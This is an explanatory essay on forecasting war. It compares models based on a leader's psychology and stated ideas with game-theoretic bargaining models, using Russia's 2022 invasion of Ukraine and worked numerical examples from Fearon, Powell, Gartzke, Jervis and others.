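# Predicting War: A Leader's Psychology and Stated Ideas Compared with Game-Theoretic Models of His Interests

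## The dispute and how a forecast is judged

People who try to foresee wars disagree about what to study. Some work out what a state or its ruler would gain and lose by fighting, and expect the choice with the greatest net benefit. Others study what the ruler believes, what he has said he wants, and how much danger he will accept. This disagreement became a public dispute after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, because many specialists had weighed what Russia would lose by invading and concluded that it would not invade.

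Many experts who doubted that Russia would launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine were wrong about the invasion but right about much of the harm it would do to Russia. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) reviews expert forecasts, mostly in English, from late 2021 up to the invasion. Most of the forecasters thought an all-out attack improbable, and a great many argued that sanctions, isolation and a grinding occupation would hurt Russia and weaken its regime at home. Russia did then suffer heavily, and its government had had plenty of information suggesting that it would. The forecasters were less accurate about the fighting itself, as few thought Ukraine could stop an advance on Kyiv outright. Driedger and Polianskii admit that they too had thought a full-scale invasion unlikely, for largely the same reasons.

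### From the first build-up to the invasion

Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and then backed armed separatists in the Donbas, a region in eastern Ukraine. In late March and early April 2021 it moved tens of thousands of extra troops to the Ukrainian border, called this an exercise, and began to pull them back in late April. In *Armed conflict in Ukraine and the risk of spillover*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace-research institute SIPRI, Davis judged the deployment more likely to be posturing than a prelude to invasion.

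On 12 July 2021 President Vladimir Putin published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people and that Ukraine owed its present territory to the Soviet Union. The next day the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw published an analysis, *Putin's article* (2021). It identified in the essay a threat to treat the 1991 border settlement as void if Ukraine did not yield, and a thinly veiled warning of military measures. But it judged the threat to the borders "an empty, ostentatious gesture", given the international situation.

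A second build-up, apparently unconnected to any exercise, began at the end of October (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2022). By November, Davis writes, Ukrainian and Western officials put the force near the border at about 100,000 troops, and US intelligence assessed that Russia could attack with up to 175,000 early in 2022. On 7 December President Joe Biden warned Putin of strong economic penalties. Ten days later Russia presented demands that included a ban on Ukraine's joining NATO. The United States and NATO replied on 26 January and upheld the alliance's open-door policy on membership, according to a timeline from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington.

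The signals in February were contradictory. On the 11th the United States said that an invasion could happen at any moment, on the 15th Russia announced a partial withdrawal, and on the 16th the White House replied that Russia had in fact added 7,000 troops (CTV News, *A timeline of major events leading up to Russia's invasion of Ukraine*). Biden soon said he was "convinced" that Putin had decided to invade. On 21 February Putin said on television that Ukraine was an integral part of Russian history, and he recognised the two separatist republics in the Donbas as independent states. The full-scale attack began on the 24th.

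### Two kinds of model

An interest-based model forecasts that a leader or state will make the choice that best serves their interests, given the potential losses and the odds. Game-theoretic models are the formal kind. The modeller writes down the players, their options, what each would get from every outcome and what each knows about the other, then derives what each should do if the other reasons the same way. Much of this work assumes that war harms both sides, so some deal should usually suit both better.

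A psychological model is a forecast based on a particular leader's beliefs, aims, temperament and way of taking in information. One much disputed kind of evidence for it is the leader's stated ideas, meaning what he says or writes in public about history, enemies and aims.

Five days into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the economist Tyler Cowen made the case for forecasting from a leader's stated ideas in an interview with Chris Blattman, a scholar of violent conflict at the University of Chicago (*Chris Blattman on War and Centralized Power*, Conversations with Tyler, 2022). Cowen said that the people he knew who thought Putin believed his own stated ideas had tended to predict the outcome better than those who saw a game-theoretic calculation. Blattman, who had put the chance of invasion below 50 percent, did not accept this. He thought politicians' speeches were a poor guide to their intentions,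 because anyone who bargains has a reason to claim he will concede less than he really would.

Blattman also doubted that the forecasters who got it right and those who got it wrong had differed in theory. He suggested that they had differed over facts, since a forecaster who thought that Putin had a personal stake in taking Ukraine, and that he and his circle were capable of complete misjudgement, would see a higher risk of war. But those are the very things a psychological model is about, so the two men may have disagreed more about speeches than about Putin.

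### What a leader wants, what he believes, what he will risk

"It was about Putin's psychology" can mean at least three things, and any of them can be true without the others. He may have wanted something that outsiders did not believe he wanted. He may have held false beliefs about the situation. Or he may have been risk-acceptant, meaning he preferred a gamble to a sure outcome of the same expected value.

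A leader's values, beliefs and appetite for risk can each change a forecast, as an invented example shows. Suppose an interest-based forecaster assumes that staying at peace is worth 0 to the leader, a successful invasion 100 and a failed one minus 100, and that the chance of success is 40%. The expected utility of invading (each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, then added up) is 40 minus 60, or minus 20, so the forecaster expects peace. If the leader instead values success at 200, the expected utility is plus 20. If he values it at 100 but believes his chance is 70%, it is plus 40. If he shares the forecaster's values and odds, it stays at minus 20, but he may still invade if he likes gambles enough.

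Cowen had argued days earlier, in Marginal Revolution's *Putin as a man of ideas* (2022), that the attack reflected the power of ideas, above all the idea that Ukraine is not a legitimate country. He allowed that the history in Putin's speeches might also be meant for the Russian public or for foreigners. The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue in UnHerd's *The Russian invasion was a rational act* (2023) that Putin instead meant to stop the West from making Ukraine a bulwark on Russia's border, and had no intention of conquering all of it. Like Cowen, they are making a claim about what Putin was thinking, and they support it by quoting his speeches.

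False beliefs could have led Putin to invade even if he had no unusual aim. Mark Cancian, a defence analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, lists five assumptions behind the invasion in CSIS's *Putin's Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational* (2022): that Ukraine was divided, that President Volodymyr Zelensky was weak, that Russia's army was good, that Ukraine's was poor, and that Western arms would come slowly. All five proved wrong, but Cancian thinks they rested on solid data. Before the war Zelensky's approval stood at about 31%, and 40% of Ukrainians told pollsters that they would not defend the country. Driedger and Polianskii fault the Russian leadership for misplaced certainty, because it was surer of a favourable outcome than the available information justified, and they blame subordinates who told the centre what it wanted to hear. A writer for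 the Kennan Institute, an American centre for the study of Russia and its neighbours, argued that Putin read the facts with a heavy bias but that his talk of "Ukrainian Nazis" was merely a political instrument. A forecaster can therefore take a leader's beliefs seriously while disregarding his rhetoric.

Risk acceptance is the hardest of the three to interpret. Driedger and Polianskii report that Russia ran growing risks in its military operations from Georgia in 2008 through Crimea to 2022. That might reflect Putin's temperament, or failure might have become less dangerous for him personally. Tuncdogan (2025) argues the latter in *Why Many Underestimated Russia's Invasion Risk*, on the grounds that after two decades of purging and replacing the elite, Putin no longer had much to fear from it if a gamble went wrong. If so, he need not have been unusually drawn to risk, and an interest-based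 model would have been adequate as long as it used Putin's interests rather than Russia's.

Driedger and Polianskii conclude that the failure did not come from an inherent flaw in reasoning from costs and benefits, since a cost-benefit model can include all these factors. It would still fail to predict an attack by a leader who acted on emotion or thought attacking was the fitting response to an affront. Forecasters would also have to find out a leader's peculiar aims and errors beforehand to include them in the model.

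### "Rational" in three senses

Much of the argument about Putin is over whether he was rational, but people use the word in different senses. It can mean that a leader's choices consistently serve his own aims, whatever they are. It can also mean that he reasons well from the evidence, or that he pursues what the speaker takes to be his country's interest.

Rationality in the thin sense means serving one's own aims, and most game theory requires nothing more. The political scientist Steven Taylor relied on a similar sense in *Is Putin "Irrational"?*, published by Outside the Beltway in the first week of the war. He complained that commentators were using "irrational" for acts that were immoral, risky or mistaken, and pointed out that a man must calculate before he can miscalculate. One reader replied that restoring an empire was an emotional and therefore irrational goal, but that objection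 concerns Putin's aims and does not refute Taylor's point about calculation.

Mearsheimer and Rosato set a higher bar for rationality. To them, policymakers are rational if they rely on a credible theory of how the world works, and a state is rational if its decision comes out of real deliberation, whether or not the decision is moral or succeeds. They think Russia met this standard. The historian Roberts (2024), in *Review of Mearsheimer Rosatos How States Think*, objects to the deliberation test because Stalin could reason his way to a policy alone. He adds that a ruler's worldview can matter even when strategy explains a decision. In his example, Hitler may have had strategic reasons to attack the Soviet Union, but he saw war as the remedy because of his worldview.

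Shifting between senses does the most damage in forecasting. An analyst starts from the thin sense (Putin has survived for two decades, so he must be able to match means to ends) and ends with the national interest (so he will not do something so bad for Russia), which does not follow. Tuncdogan quotes the strategist Lawrence Freedman, who had come to think an invasion possible but found it "such a self-evidently stupid move" that he assumed Putin had better options. Whether the move was stupid depends on whose interests and beliefs are used to judge it. Once the invasion had gone badly, others made the same mistake in reverse and inferred from the damage to Russia that Putin must have lost his reason.

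A psychological model does not require the leader to be mad. Cowen, who stressed Putin's ideas, rejected the view that Putin was a madman beyond prediction and pointed to his earlier invasions of Ukraine (*How did the IR community get Russia/Ukraine so wrong?*, 2022). If a leader's odd beliefs are stable, they help a forecaster.

### Explaining, predicting and keeping score

Now that the invasion is known, anyone can raise the value of conquest, the leader's confidence or his taste for gambling in the invented sums above until the model results in war. Each change explains the invasion equally well, so the invasion alone cannot show which is right. The statistician Shmueli (2011) warns in *To Explain or to Predict?* that researchers in many fields assume a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. An account of Putin's motives written in 2023 may be true and still give little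 evidence of what its author could have foreseen in 2021.

Predicting whether a war will come is also different from predicting when it will start, how large it will be and how it will turn out. Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War*, observe that the attack was no surprise but its immediate outcome was astonishing. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found that some commentators were right about either the attack or its outcome but wrong about the other. The strategist Edward Luttwak said that Russia would struggle to conquer Ukraine and that Putin, being no fool, would therefore not try. The Russian nationalist writer Anatoly Karlin foresaw the invasion but expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse within a week. Richard Hanania, an American commentator, made much the same forecasts as Karlin. He later explained that he had counted on Russia's overwhelming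 military power, so his error about the outcome had helped him predict the attack correctly.

Forecasts also differ in the probability they give to war. Blattman asked Cowen whether the person who said 80% was correct or the person who said 20%. Such forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with war counted as 1 and no war as 0. Lower scores are better. If war comes, a forecast of 35% scores 0.65 squared, or about 0.42.

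| Forecast of war | Score if war comes | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.90 |

A forecaster's score on a single crisis is mostly luck. Suppose the true chance of war is 35%. A forecaster who says 35% is exactly right, but war will still come in about 35 of every 100 such crises, and each time she will score worse than a rival who said 65%. Her skill shows only in the average over all hundred, which would be about 0.23 for her and 0.32 for him (lower is better).

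The outcome of one war should shift the odds between the two kinds of model by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that outcome. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster using a psychological model put the chance of invasion at 70% and one using an interest-based model put it at 20%. If the invasion comes, the odds shift toward the psychological model by a factor of 3.5 (70/20). An onlooker who had thought the two models equally likely to be right should now give the psychological model a 78% chance of being right. An onlooker who had begun at 20% should rise only to about 47%.

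Crises that end without war also count when judging forecasts. If the two forecasters had given the same probabilities in April 2021, when Russian troops massed and then began to leave, the outcome would have favored the interest-based model, which gave peace an 80% chance while its rival gave it 30%. After both episodes, the onlooker who started at even odds would be 57% confident in the rival.

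Even this makes the comparison look cleaner than it is, because hardly anyone derived a number from a model and wrote it down in advance, and neither approach consistently led to the same answer. Some of those who expected no invasion argued that Putin was cautious by character. Mearsheimer, who reasons from the balance of power, is one of the few scholars Cowen credits with seeing the danger.

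## How game-theoretic models explain war and what they can predict

Game theorists treat war as a puzzle because it harms both sides. If two governments could foresee how a war would end, both would do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe how scholars moved from seeing war as a pursuit of victory to seeing it as a failure of bargaining, and note that the newer view has displaced the older one in widely used textbooks.

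The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard version of the theory in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked what could stop two rational governments from finding a deal that both would prefer to war.

### Why some deal should beat war

Suppose two rulers, A and B, dispute a territory that they could split in any proportion. The whole territory is worth 1 to each. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b. On average, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

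A deal that gives A a share x leaves B with 1 − x. A prefers the deal to war if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which means x is less than p + b. So both sides prefer a deal to war whenever x is between p − a and p + b. This bargaining range is a + b wide, and it exists as long as fighting causes either side any loss.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and he would lose 0.15 by fighting, while B would lose 0.20. War is then worth 0.45 to A (0.60 − 0.15) and 0.20 to B (0.40 − 0.20). These values add up to only 0.65 because the fighting would consume the other 0.35. Any deal that gives A between 0.45 and 0.80 is better for both than war. For instance, a deal that gives A 0.60 and B 0.40 leaves each better off than war would.

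Fearon used this result against the simpler argument that a leader goes to war when he expects to gain more than he loses. The earlier calculations about invading or staying at peace relied on that argument, which leaves out the option of demanding concessions. If A can expect 0.45 from a war, he can demand 0.60 without fighting, and B should prefer to concede it.

Wanting the territory very badly does not rule out a deal either. Fearon expresses the cost of war relative to the value of the stakes. If A valued the territory three times as much as before, and war would do him the same damage, his cost would fall from 0.15 to 0.05. He would demand more, but any deal from 0.55 to 0.80 would still be acceptable to both rulers.

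The result depends on three assumptions. The rulers must be able to divide the prize, or to make up the difference with money or concessions on another issue. They must not be risk-acceptant; Fearon doubted that many leaders are, but named Hitler as a possible exception. They must also recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if neither knows it.

In Fearon's model, the heavy losses that many experts foresaw for Russia widen the range of deals that both sides should prefer to war. Both sides then have a lot to lose by not agreeing, but they may still fail to agree. Fearon wrote his article to explain why this sometimes happens.

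### When the two sides count differently

Now suppose A wrongly believes that his chance of winning is 90% and that war will cost him only 0.05. He values war at 0.85 and will accept nothing less. B has the right figures and will give up at most 0.80. No division satisfies both, so they fight, although if A also knew the true figures, both would prefer a settlement giving him between 0.45 and 0.80.

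In this example, A's two errors cause war only in combination. If A were wrong only about his odds, he would insist on 0.75, and both rulers would still accept any deal between 0.75 and 0.80. If he were wrong only about the cost, he would settle for 0.55. No such deal exists when the two rulers' estimates of A's chances differ by more than the sum of the costs they expect. Here the estimates differ by 0.30 and the expected costs add up to 0.25.

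Fearon's rationalist theory excludes errors such as a ruler overrating his army out of patriotic feeling or because war is too complicated to predict. Two fully rational people with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so if they disagree, each must know something the other does not. They could still avoid the war by sharing what they know, but each has reasons to mislead the other. A ruler who exaggerates his strength may get better terms, and one who reveals a real strength may lose the advantage it gives him.

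Russia and Japan were in this position before their war of 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to well over 100%. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan could not simply tell Russia this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

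Private information can also lead to war when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A knows that his chance of winning is 60% and his cost of fighting is 0.15, but knows only that B's cost lies between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely. B will fight if A demands more than 0.60 plus her cost, so a demand of 0.60 is safe. A higher demand gets A more if B accepts, but leads to war if she refuses. A's best demand on average is 0.725, which B rejects whenever her cost is below 0.125, or about 31% of the time. A can expect about 0.64 from this demand, slightly more than the safe 0.60, so he can rationally accept a 31% risk of war for the chance of a better deal.

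A could ask B what she would fight over, but B would do best to claim that she would fight over everything, even if she wouldn't. Fearon shows that adding such statements, which B loses nothing by making, to the model changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. B can make her threat credible by mobilising troops or staking her reputation on it, but those steps can make war more likely.

In *Information problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, İdrisoğlu and Spaniel (2024) apply this cause to the 2022 invasion. They argue that poor relations between Russia's civilian and military institutions had left the army unprepared and the Kremlin unaware of the army's condition. Ukraine had reports of these problems and knew its own resolve. Russia therefore demanded more than Ukraine was willing to give.

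This may not count as rational ignorance, since flattering subordinates helped misinform the Kremlin about its own army. A strictly rational ruler would also have taken Ukraine's refusal to give way as a sign that it might be stronger than he had thought. Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear case, in any international crisis, of leaders lowering their estimate of their chances of winning because an opponent stood firm. He concluded that the limits of human reasoning might explain more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. If so, one of this interest-based model's main explanations for war depends on the kind of error that a psychological model is meant to detect.

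### Deals that would not last

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that a lack of information explains some wars poorly. If ignorance caused a war, the two sides should become more peaceful as they learn about each other. But British leaders became less willing to satisfy Hitler as they grew surer of his aims. In 1938 they were unsure how far those aims extended and made concessions to find out. They became increasingly sure after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939.

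Powell's alternative is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal that is better than war, but one of them could not be trusted to keep it. Suppose everyone agrees that A has a 60% chance of winning a war today and that the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.6 times 0.8, or 0.48, to A. Everyone also knows that B is growing stronger and that A's chance will be only 30% next year. B could then get 0.7 times 0.8, or 0.56, by fighting, so she will accept no less, which leaves A with at most 0.44 from then on. A attacks now if he cares enough about the long run.

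B would like to prevent this by promising A half of the prize for ever. But next year she will be strong enough to take back part of it, and no court or police force can make her keep her word. Even if she gave A the whole prize this year, that would not make up for the many years of smaller shares that follow. With these figures, a patient A attacks if B's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. For smaller shifts, the losses both sides avoid by not fighting are enough to keep the peace.

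In Fearon's account, the declining ruler fears the peace he will have to accept later, even if he expects no later attack from his rival. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders watched Russia's military power grow and worried about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have promised restraint there to avoid a war, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making.

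Commitment problems also arise when striking first brings a large advantage. With the original costs of 0.15 and 0.2, no peace is stable if A's chance of winning is more than 35 percentage points higher when he attacks than when B does. Fearon thought this rarely caused wars by itself, since even in July 1914 leaders did not reason in those terms. He found the commitment problem a more convincing explanation for disputes over land that would strengthen whoever holds it. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Powell shows that all these cases share one mechanism, in which power shifts too fast for the savings from peace to compensate.

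Smith (2024) argues in *Commitment problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine* that this logic is relevant to both governments' decisions. Russia may have expected Ukraine to become stronger and more closely tied to the West, and preferred to fight before that happened. Ukraine may have feared, as Finland had, that Russia would use any concession to extract the next one. Neither government had much reason to trust a new agreement after the Minsk accords of 2014 and 2015 failed to end the war in the Donbas.

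### Stakes that nobody can divide

Fearon's remaining cause of war is a prize that the two sides cannot share. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after quarrelling over the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could lead rational states to war, but he thought it seldom did, because states usually quarrel over several things at once and can trade one against another. When they cannot, the obstacle is more often domestic politics than the nature of the prize.

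Powell went further and denied that this was a separate cause. If A would win a throne by war with a probability of 60%, both sides would be better off drawing lots with the same odds, because they would avoid the fighting. But the loser of the draw would go to war anyway instead of honouring the result, so the obstacle is again a commitment problem. Powell therefore counts two rationalist causes of war instead of Fearon's three.

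In the war in Ukraine, the indivisible prize would be control of the country. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* allows that Russia's leaders may have thought they could not share control with the West, and may have trusted any agreement so little that even a poor chance of direct control seemed worth taking. Rosa and Benati (2025), in *The Alliance Dilemma and the Onset of War*, infer from the advance on Kyiv that Russia wanted the whole country under a friendly government. Russia and Ukraine could have divided the Donbas, but it is hard to see how they could have shared the right to choose Ukraine's government. An essay in the Journal of Democracy, *Why Ukraine Shouldn’t Negotiate with Putin*, adds that one indivisible issue can also block agreement on land and resources if the parties link those to it.

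In January 2022, an analyst could have used Fearon's model to argue that the risk of invasion was high, but only if he believed that Moscow had badly misjudged how a war would go, expected its position to weaken if it waited, or would accept nothing short of control. He could not have learned from the model whether any of these was true.

### Can outsiders see what tips a crisis into war?

Fearon's theory led Erik Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, to the discouraging conclusion that the outbreak of war belongs in a statistical model's error term, the part that the measured variables leave unexplained. He reasoned that the two governments have also observed most of what forecasters can observe.

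If everyone knows that A has the larger army, A will demand more and B will concede more, so the army's size will affect the terms of the deal without making war more likely. The same is true of sanctions, alliances and any other known advantage. War happens when A demands more than B will accept. If a visible sign showed in advance that A was about to demand too much, A would see it too and lower his demand. The only errors left are ones that nobody in the crisis could have foreseen. Gartzke compares this to a stock market, where prices already reflect what investors know and so move only on surprises.

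In Gartzke's view, the theory predicts peace better than war, because most pairs of countries have no serious quarrel or no means of fighting over it, and the theory is good at identifying those pairs. It may also help to predict crises. But once two countries have both the means and the motive to fight, he thought that forecasts of which crises would become wars would do little better than chance. If he was right, an observer in the winter of 2021–22 could have known that Russia and Ukraine were among the few pairs of countries at real risk of war, but not much more.

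The comparison with chance was too strong, because it came partly from a mistake in Gartzke's proof. He had overlooked that a state will moderate its demand when it has a lot to lose from a war. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke, 2003) corrected the mistake. In Gartzke's example, two states dispute $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. Fighting would cost $20 for the state that makes the demand and anything up to $50 for the other. The correction lowers the risk of war in this example from 50% to 30%.

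Coletta and Gartzke concluded that the theory is harder to test than Gartzke had thought, because its predictions depend on costs that researchers can hardly measure. But the correction also means that visible costs affect the risk of war. Take the earlier example, in which A did not know B's cost. If A's own cost doubles from 0.15 to 0.30, he lowers his demand to 0.65 and the risk of war drops from 31% to 12.5%. So the experts who counted Russia's likely losses had evidence that war was less likely, but not enough to rule it out.

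Gartzke's argument also requires that leaders be right on average. He quotes Fearon's earlier remark that academics will predict outcomes better than leaders only if those leaders have significant cognitive biases. This is a large exception, because if a ruler always overrates his army, or surrounds himself with people who do, an outsider who knows this can predict a demand that the ruler does not recognise as excessive. Gartzke also makes an exception for outsiders with access to what one side is hiding. He thought researchers were unlikely to get such access, but intelligence services seek it.

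Commitment problems are the hardest case for Gartzke because both governments can see the danger and still be unable to remove it by bargaining. He tried to set these problems aside by asking how such wars end. If the final settlement solves the problem, two governments that foresaw it would have signed it at the start. Otherwise, they must fight until one is exhausted, and that prospect should deter them from war in all but extreme cases.

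This reply leaves out that fighting can prevent the shift in power. A war may destroy the rising state's army or take the land that would have made it strong, so the settlement afterward holds. Sometimes a treaty could do the same. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. But this works only if the state can give up that strength reliably, and it might also break a promise not to become strong.

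Expected shifts in power are also easier to observe than secret resolve, since economic growth, arms deliveries and talks about alliances are often public. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online text on data analysis, describes a test of whether conflict was more likely to break out when the balance of power between two countries was about to change, using data on pairs of countries from 1816 to 2010. Forecasting would be harder than this test, because the forecaster, like the leader deciding whether to attack, would have to estimate the change before it happened.

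Observers could see that power was shifting toward Ukraine but could reasonably disagree about how much. Rosa and Benati write that Western weapons began to arrive in the autumn of 2021 and came faster as the crisis grew, but that membership of NATO or the European Union was never a viable option for Ukraine in this period. A Western analyst might have concluded that Russia would be nearly as strong relative to Ukraine in five years and had no need to hurry. Putin may have expected a larger decline. The commitment problem depends on his expectation, so a forecaster who measured the shift correctly could still have mispredicted his decision.

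### Payoffs chosen after the event

The main objection to Fearon's theory is that it assumes what leaders value instead of explaining it. In the examples above, the cost of war to A fell to 0.05 once because he underestimated the damage and once because he cared more about the prize. It could also fall because other people would bear most of the damage. De Vogel and Sun (2024), in *Crisis bargaining, domestic politics and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, argue that the structure of Putin's regime removed the usual domestic constraints on starting a war.

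After any war, then, an analyst can adjust this model, like the simpler calculations before it, until no deal is possible in it. Gartzke warns of the same circularity when researchers infer a leader's resolve from the fact that he fought. He adds that counterexamples cannot easily refute the theory, because it allows the same conditions to lead to war on one occasion and peace on another.

The outcome of Rosa and Benati's game depends heavily on the payoffs. Russia, Ukraine and NATO have the same options in 2014 and in 2022. Russia takes territory and Ukraine yields in the 2014 game, but war becomes a real possibility in the 2022 game because the players now rank the outcomes differently. Russia, for example, now prefers a local war to a Ukrainian surrender without a fight, since a war would serve as a warning to other former Soviet republics. In Fearon's terms, the attacker now gains something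 from fighting itself. If that gain outweighs the costs to both sides, there is no deal that both would accept.

Rosa and Benati published this three and a half years after the invasion, but some of their evidence for the new ranking dates from before it, including Russia's harder demands and the placing of its troops for an advance on Kyiv. A modeller could have used that evidence in early 2022 to write down Russia's payoffs and derive a forecast, and a wrong forecast would have counted against the model or the payoffs. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita built a forecasting model that works this way, using experts' estimates.

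Fearon concedes that government secrecy and the lack of a world authority to enforce promises cannot alone explain why one crisis ends in war and another does not, because both are always present. He thinks more specific models can, because they include quantities that vary, such as how much a state would lose by fighting and how fast power shifts. These models predict that, across many crises, war should be rarer when the attacker has more to lose and more common when a large shift in power is approaching, which can be tested. Coletta and Gartzke caution that even these comparisons may mislead if, for instance, the states with the most to lose also tend to face unusual opponents.

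After a war, the theory can still help to eliminate explanations of why that particular war happened, as Wolford (2024) recommends in *The bargaining framework and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*. For example, if records showed that the Kremlin had judged both armies correctly, they would cast serious doubt on İdrisoğlu and Spaniel's account of its ignorance.

Two people can use the same model and make different forecasts. With the invented figures above, someone who values the attacker's expected losses at 0.15 will forecast a 31% risk of war, and someone who values them at 0.30 will forecast 12.5%. To choose between the forecasts, they would have to find out what the leader himself expects to lose and how much he minds losing it.

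## How a leader's psychology can change the decision

Two leaders with the same army and the same opponent may choose differently because they want different things, believe different things or decide in different ways. Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues sort the psychological research on foreign policy this way in *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations* (2017). An interest-based model can include a leader's wants as payoffs and his beliefs as probabilities. His way of deciding is harder to include, because the model assumes that he picks the option with the highest expected utility.

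### Seeing what one expects to see

Jervis (1968) argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that leaders tend to fit new information into what they already believe about an opponent. They do so most when the information is ambiguous and the belief is firm. Jervis cites an experiment in which Bruner and Postman showed people playing cards, some with the suit colours reversed. People took longer to recognise the reversed cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones at first.

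Jervis did not think this habit was necessarily irrational. Evidence about another state's intentions is nearly always ambiguous, partly because states deceive one another. A government that changed its mind after every stray report would never settle on a view. Jervis thought that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, and Neville Chamberlain, who was wrong, handled evidence in much the same way, since each interpreted every Nazi move to fit what he already believed.

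Fearon's theory requires two rational people with the same information to arrive at the same odds. Hafner-Burton and colleagues offer the 2003 Iraq war as a counterexample. The Clinton and Bush administrations had much the same information about Iraq, but Bush's officials held very different beliefs, including that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators. A defender of the interest-based model could answer that the attacks of September 2001 had also changed what the United States wanted, but that would not explain why Saddam Hussein failed to see that the Americans would attack unless he proved he had dismantled his weapons, despite their repeated signals.

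People also misjudge why others act as they do. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) describes an experiment in which participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed the writers' real opinions. Even when participants knew that a writer had not chosen his side, they largely assumed that he believed what he wrote. People also explain an enemy's hostile and friendly acts differently. In interviews, political activists in five Middle Eastern countries attributed their adversaries' hostile acts to the adversaries' nature and their friendly acts to circumstances. A ruler who thinks this way will see his opponent's concessions as forced and expect him to take them back later. The ruler then faces a commitment problem even if his opponent would have kept the deal.

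A modeller can include all of this by giving the leader different probabilities. To forecast with the model, he must learn what the leader believes about the opponent before the crisis. Some scholars try to infer these beliefs from speeches, but the two Putin speeches that Consuelo Thiers scored date from the last days before the invasion, which would have left a forecaster little time.

Jervis suggests a warning sign that may appear earlier, when someone's beliefs all favour the same policy but have no logical connection. In 1939, Finns who thought giving the Soviet Union a base would be disastrous also tended to think Moscow would back down if Finland refused, while those who thought a base would do little harm expected Moscow to fight. The harm a base would do to Finland has little bearing on whether Moscow would fight for it, so Jervis suspected that people had chosen their beliefs partly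 to make the decision easier.

### Overconfidence and flattering advisers

Most people overrate themselves. Kahneman and Renshon report a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better teachers than the average at their institution. Founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, but only about a third succeed. Financial analysts making predictions in their own field were as overconfident as students.

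Two rulers who are each moderately overconfident can end up at war. In the earlier example, A has a 60% chance of winning and B has 40%, and fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.15 and B's by 0.20. If each overrates their own chance by 20 percentage points, A expects to win 80% of the time and will accept no share below 0.65 (0.80 − 0.15). B thinks A has only a 40% chance and will concede no more than 0.60 (0.40 + 0.20), so no deal satisfies both. If each overrates their chance by only 15 points, they can still agree to give A a share between 0.60 and 0.65.

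In a wargame that Kahneman and Renshon describe, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues tested the link between confidence and aggression. Each player ran an imaginary country for six rounds and could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, with a small bonus for winning. Players were generally too optimistic about how they would do, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident, though this was statistically significant only among men. The players rated themselves before the game began, so their confidence cannot have resulted from how it went. However, a game played for a small bonus is very different from a real war.

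Nearly everyone is overconfident, so to predict which crisis will end in war, a forecaster needs to know which leaders are more overconfident than most. One clue is how they get their information.

Subordinates who fear a ruler have reason to tell him what he wants to hear. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 50% chance that his army is ready for war, and asks his defence minister. The minister always says yes if the army is ready, but out of fear he also says yes 80% of the time when it is not. Hearing yes should therefore raise the ruler's confidence only to about 56%. A ruler who makes this correction is badly informed but not overconfident, and an interest-based model can treat him as uncertain. If he instead takes the minister at his word, he becomes almost certain that the army is ready when it may not be.

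Governments can protect themselves against this to some extent. Hafner-Burton and colleagues note that institutions exist partly to make information easier to obtain and to ensure that competing views are heard. Jervis recommended appointing devil's advocates, preferably people who really believe the unpopular view. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, several ships with unusually large hatches sailed to Cuba riding high in the water, a sign that their cargo was bulky but light. Jervis thought only someone trying to prove that the Soviet Union would take great risks was likely to notice this and suspect missiles.

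Outsiders can often see beforehand whether a ruler promotes people who contradict him, and whether rival agencies or a free press can bring him bad news. If bad news can't reach him through these channels, he is more likely to make large mistakes. But a forecaster must also know what the ruler wants to hear, because advisers will flatter a cautious ruler by exaggerating the dangers. Years before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some analysts had warned that its intelligence services tailored their reports to the Kremlin's biases. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* concludes that these warnings alone would not have justified a confident forecast that the Kremlin would misjudge so badly.

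### Gambling, and gambling to avoid a loss

A ruler may also know that the odds are poor and attack anyway. Driedger and Polianskii describe a risk-acceptant leader as more willing to gamble both on whether the other side will resist his demands and on how heavy the losses will be if it does.

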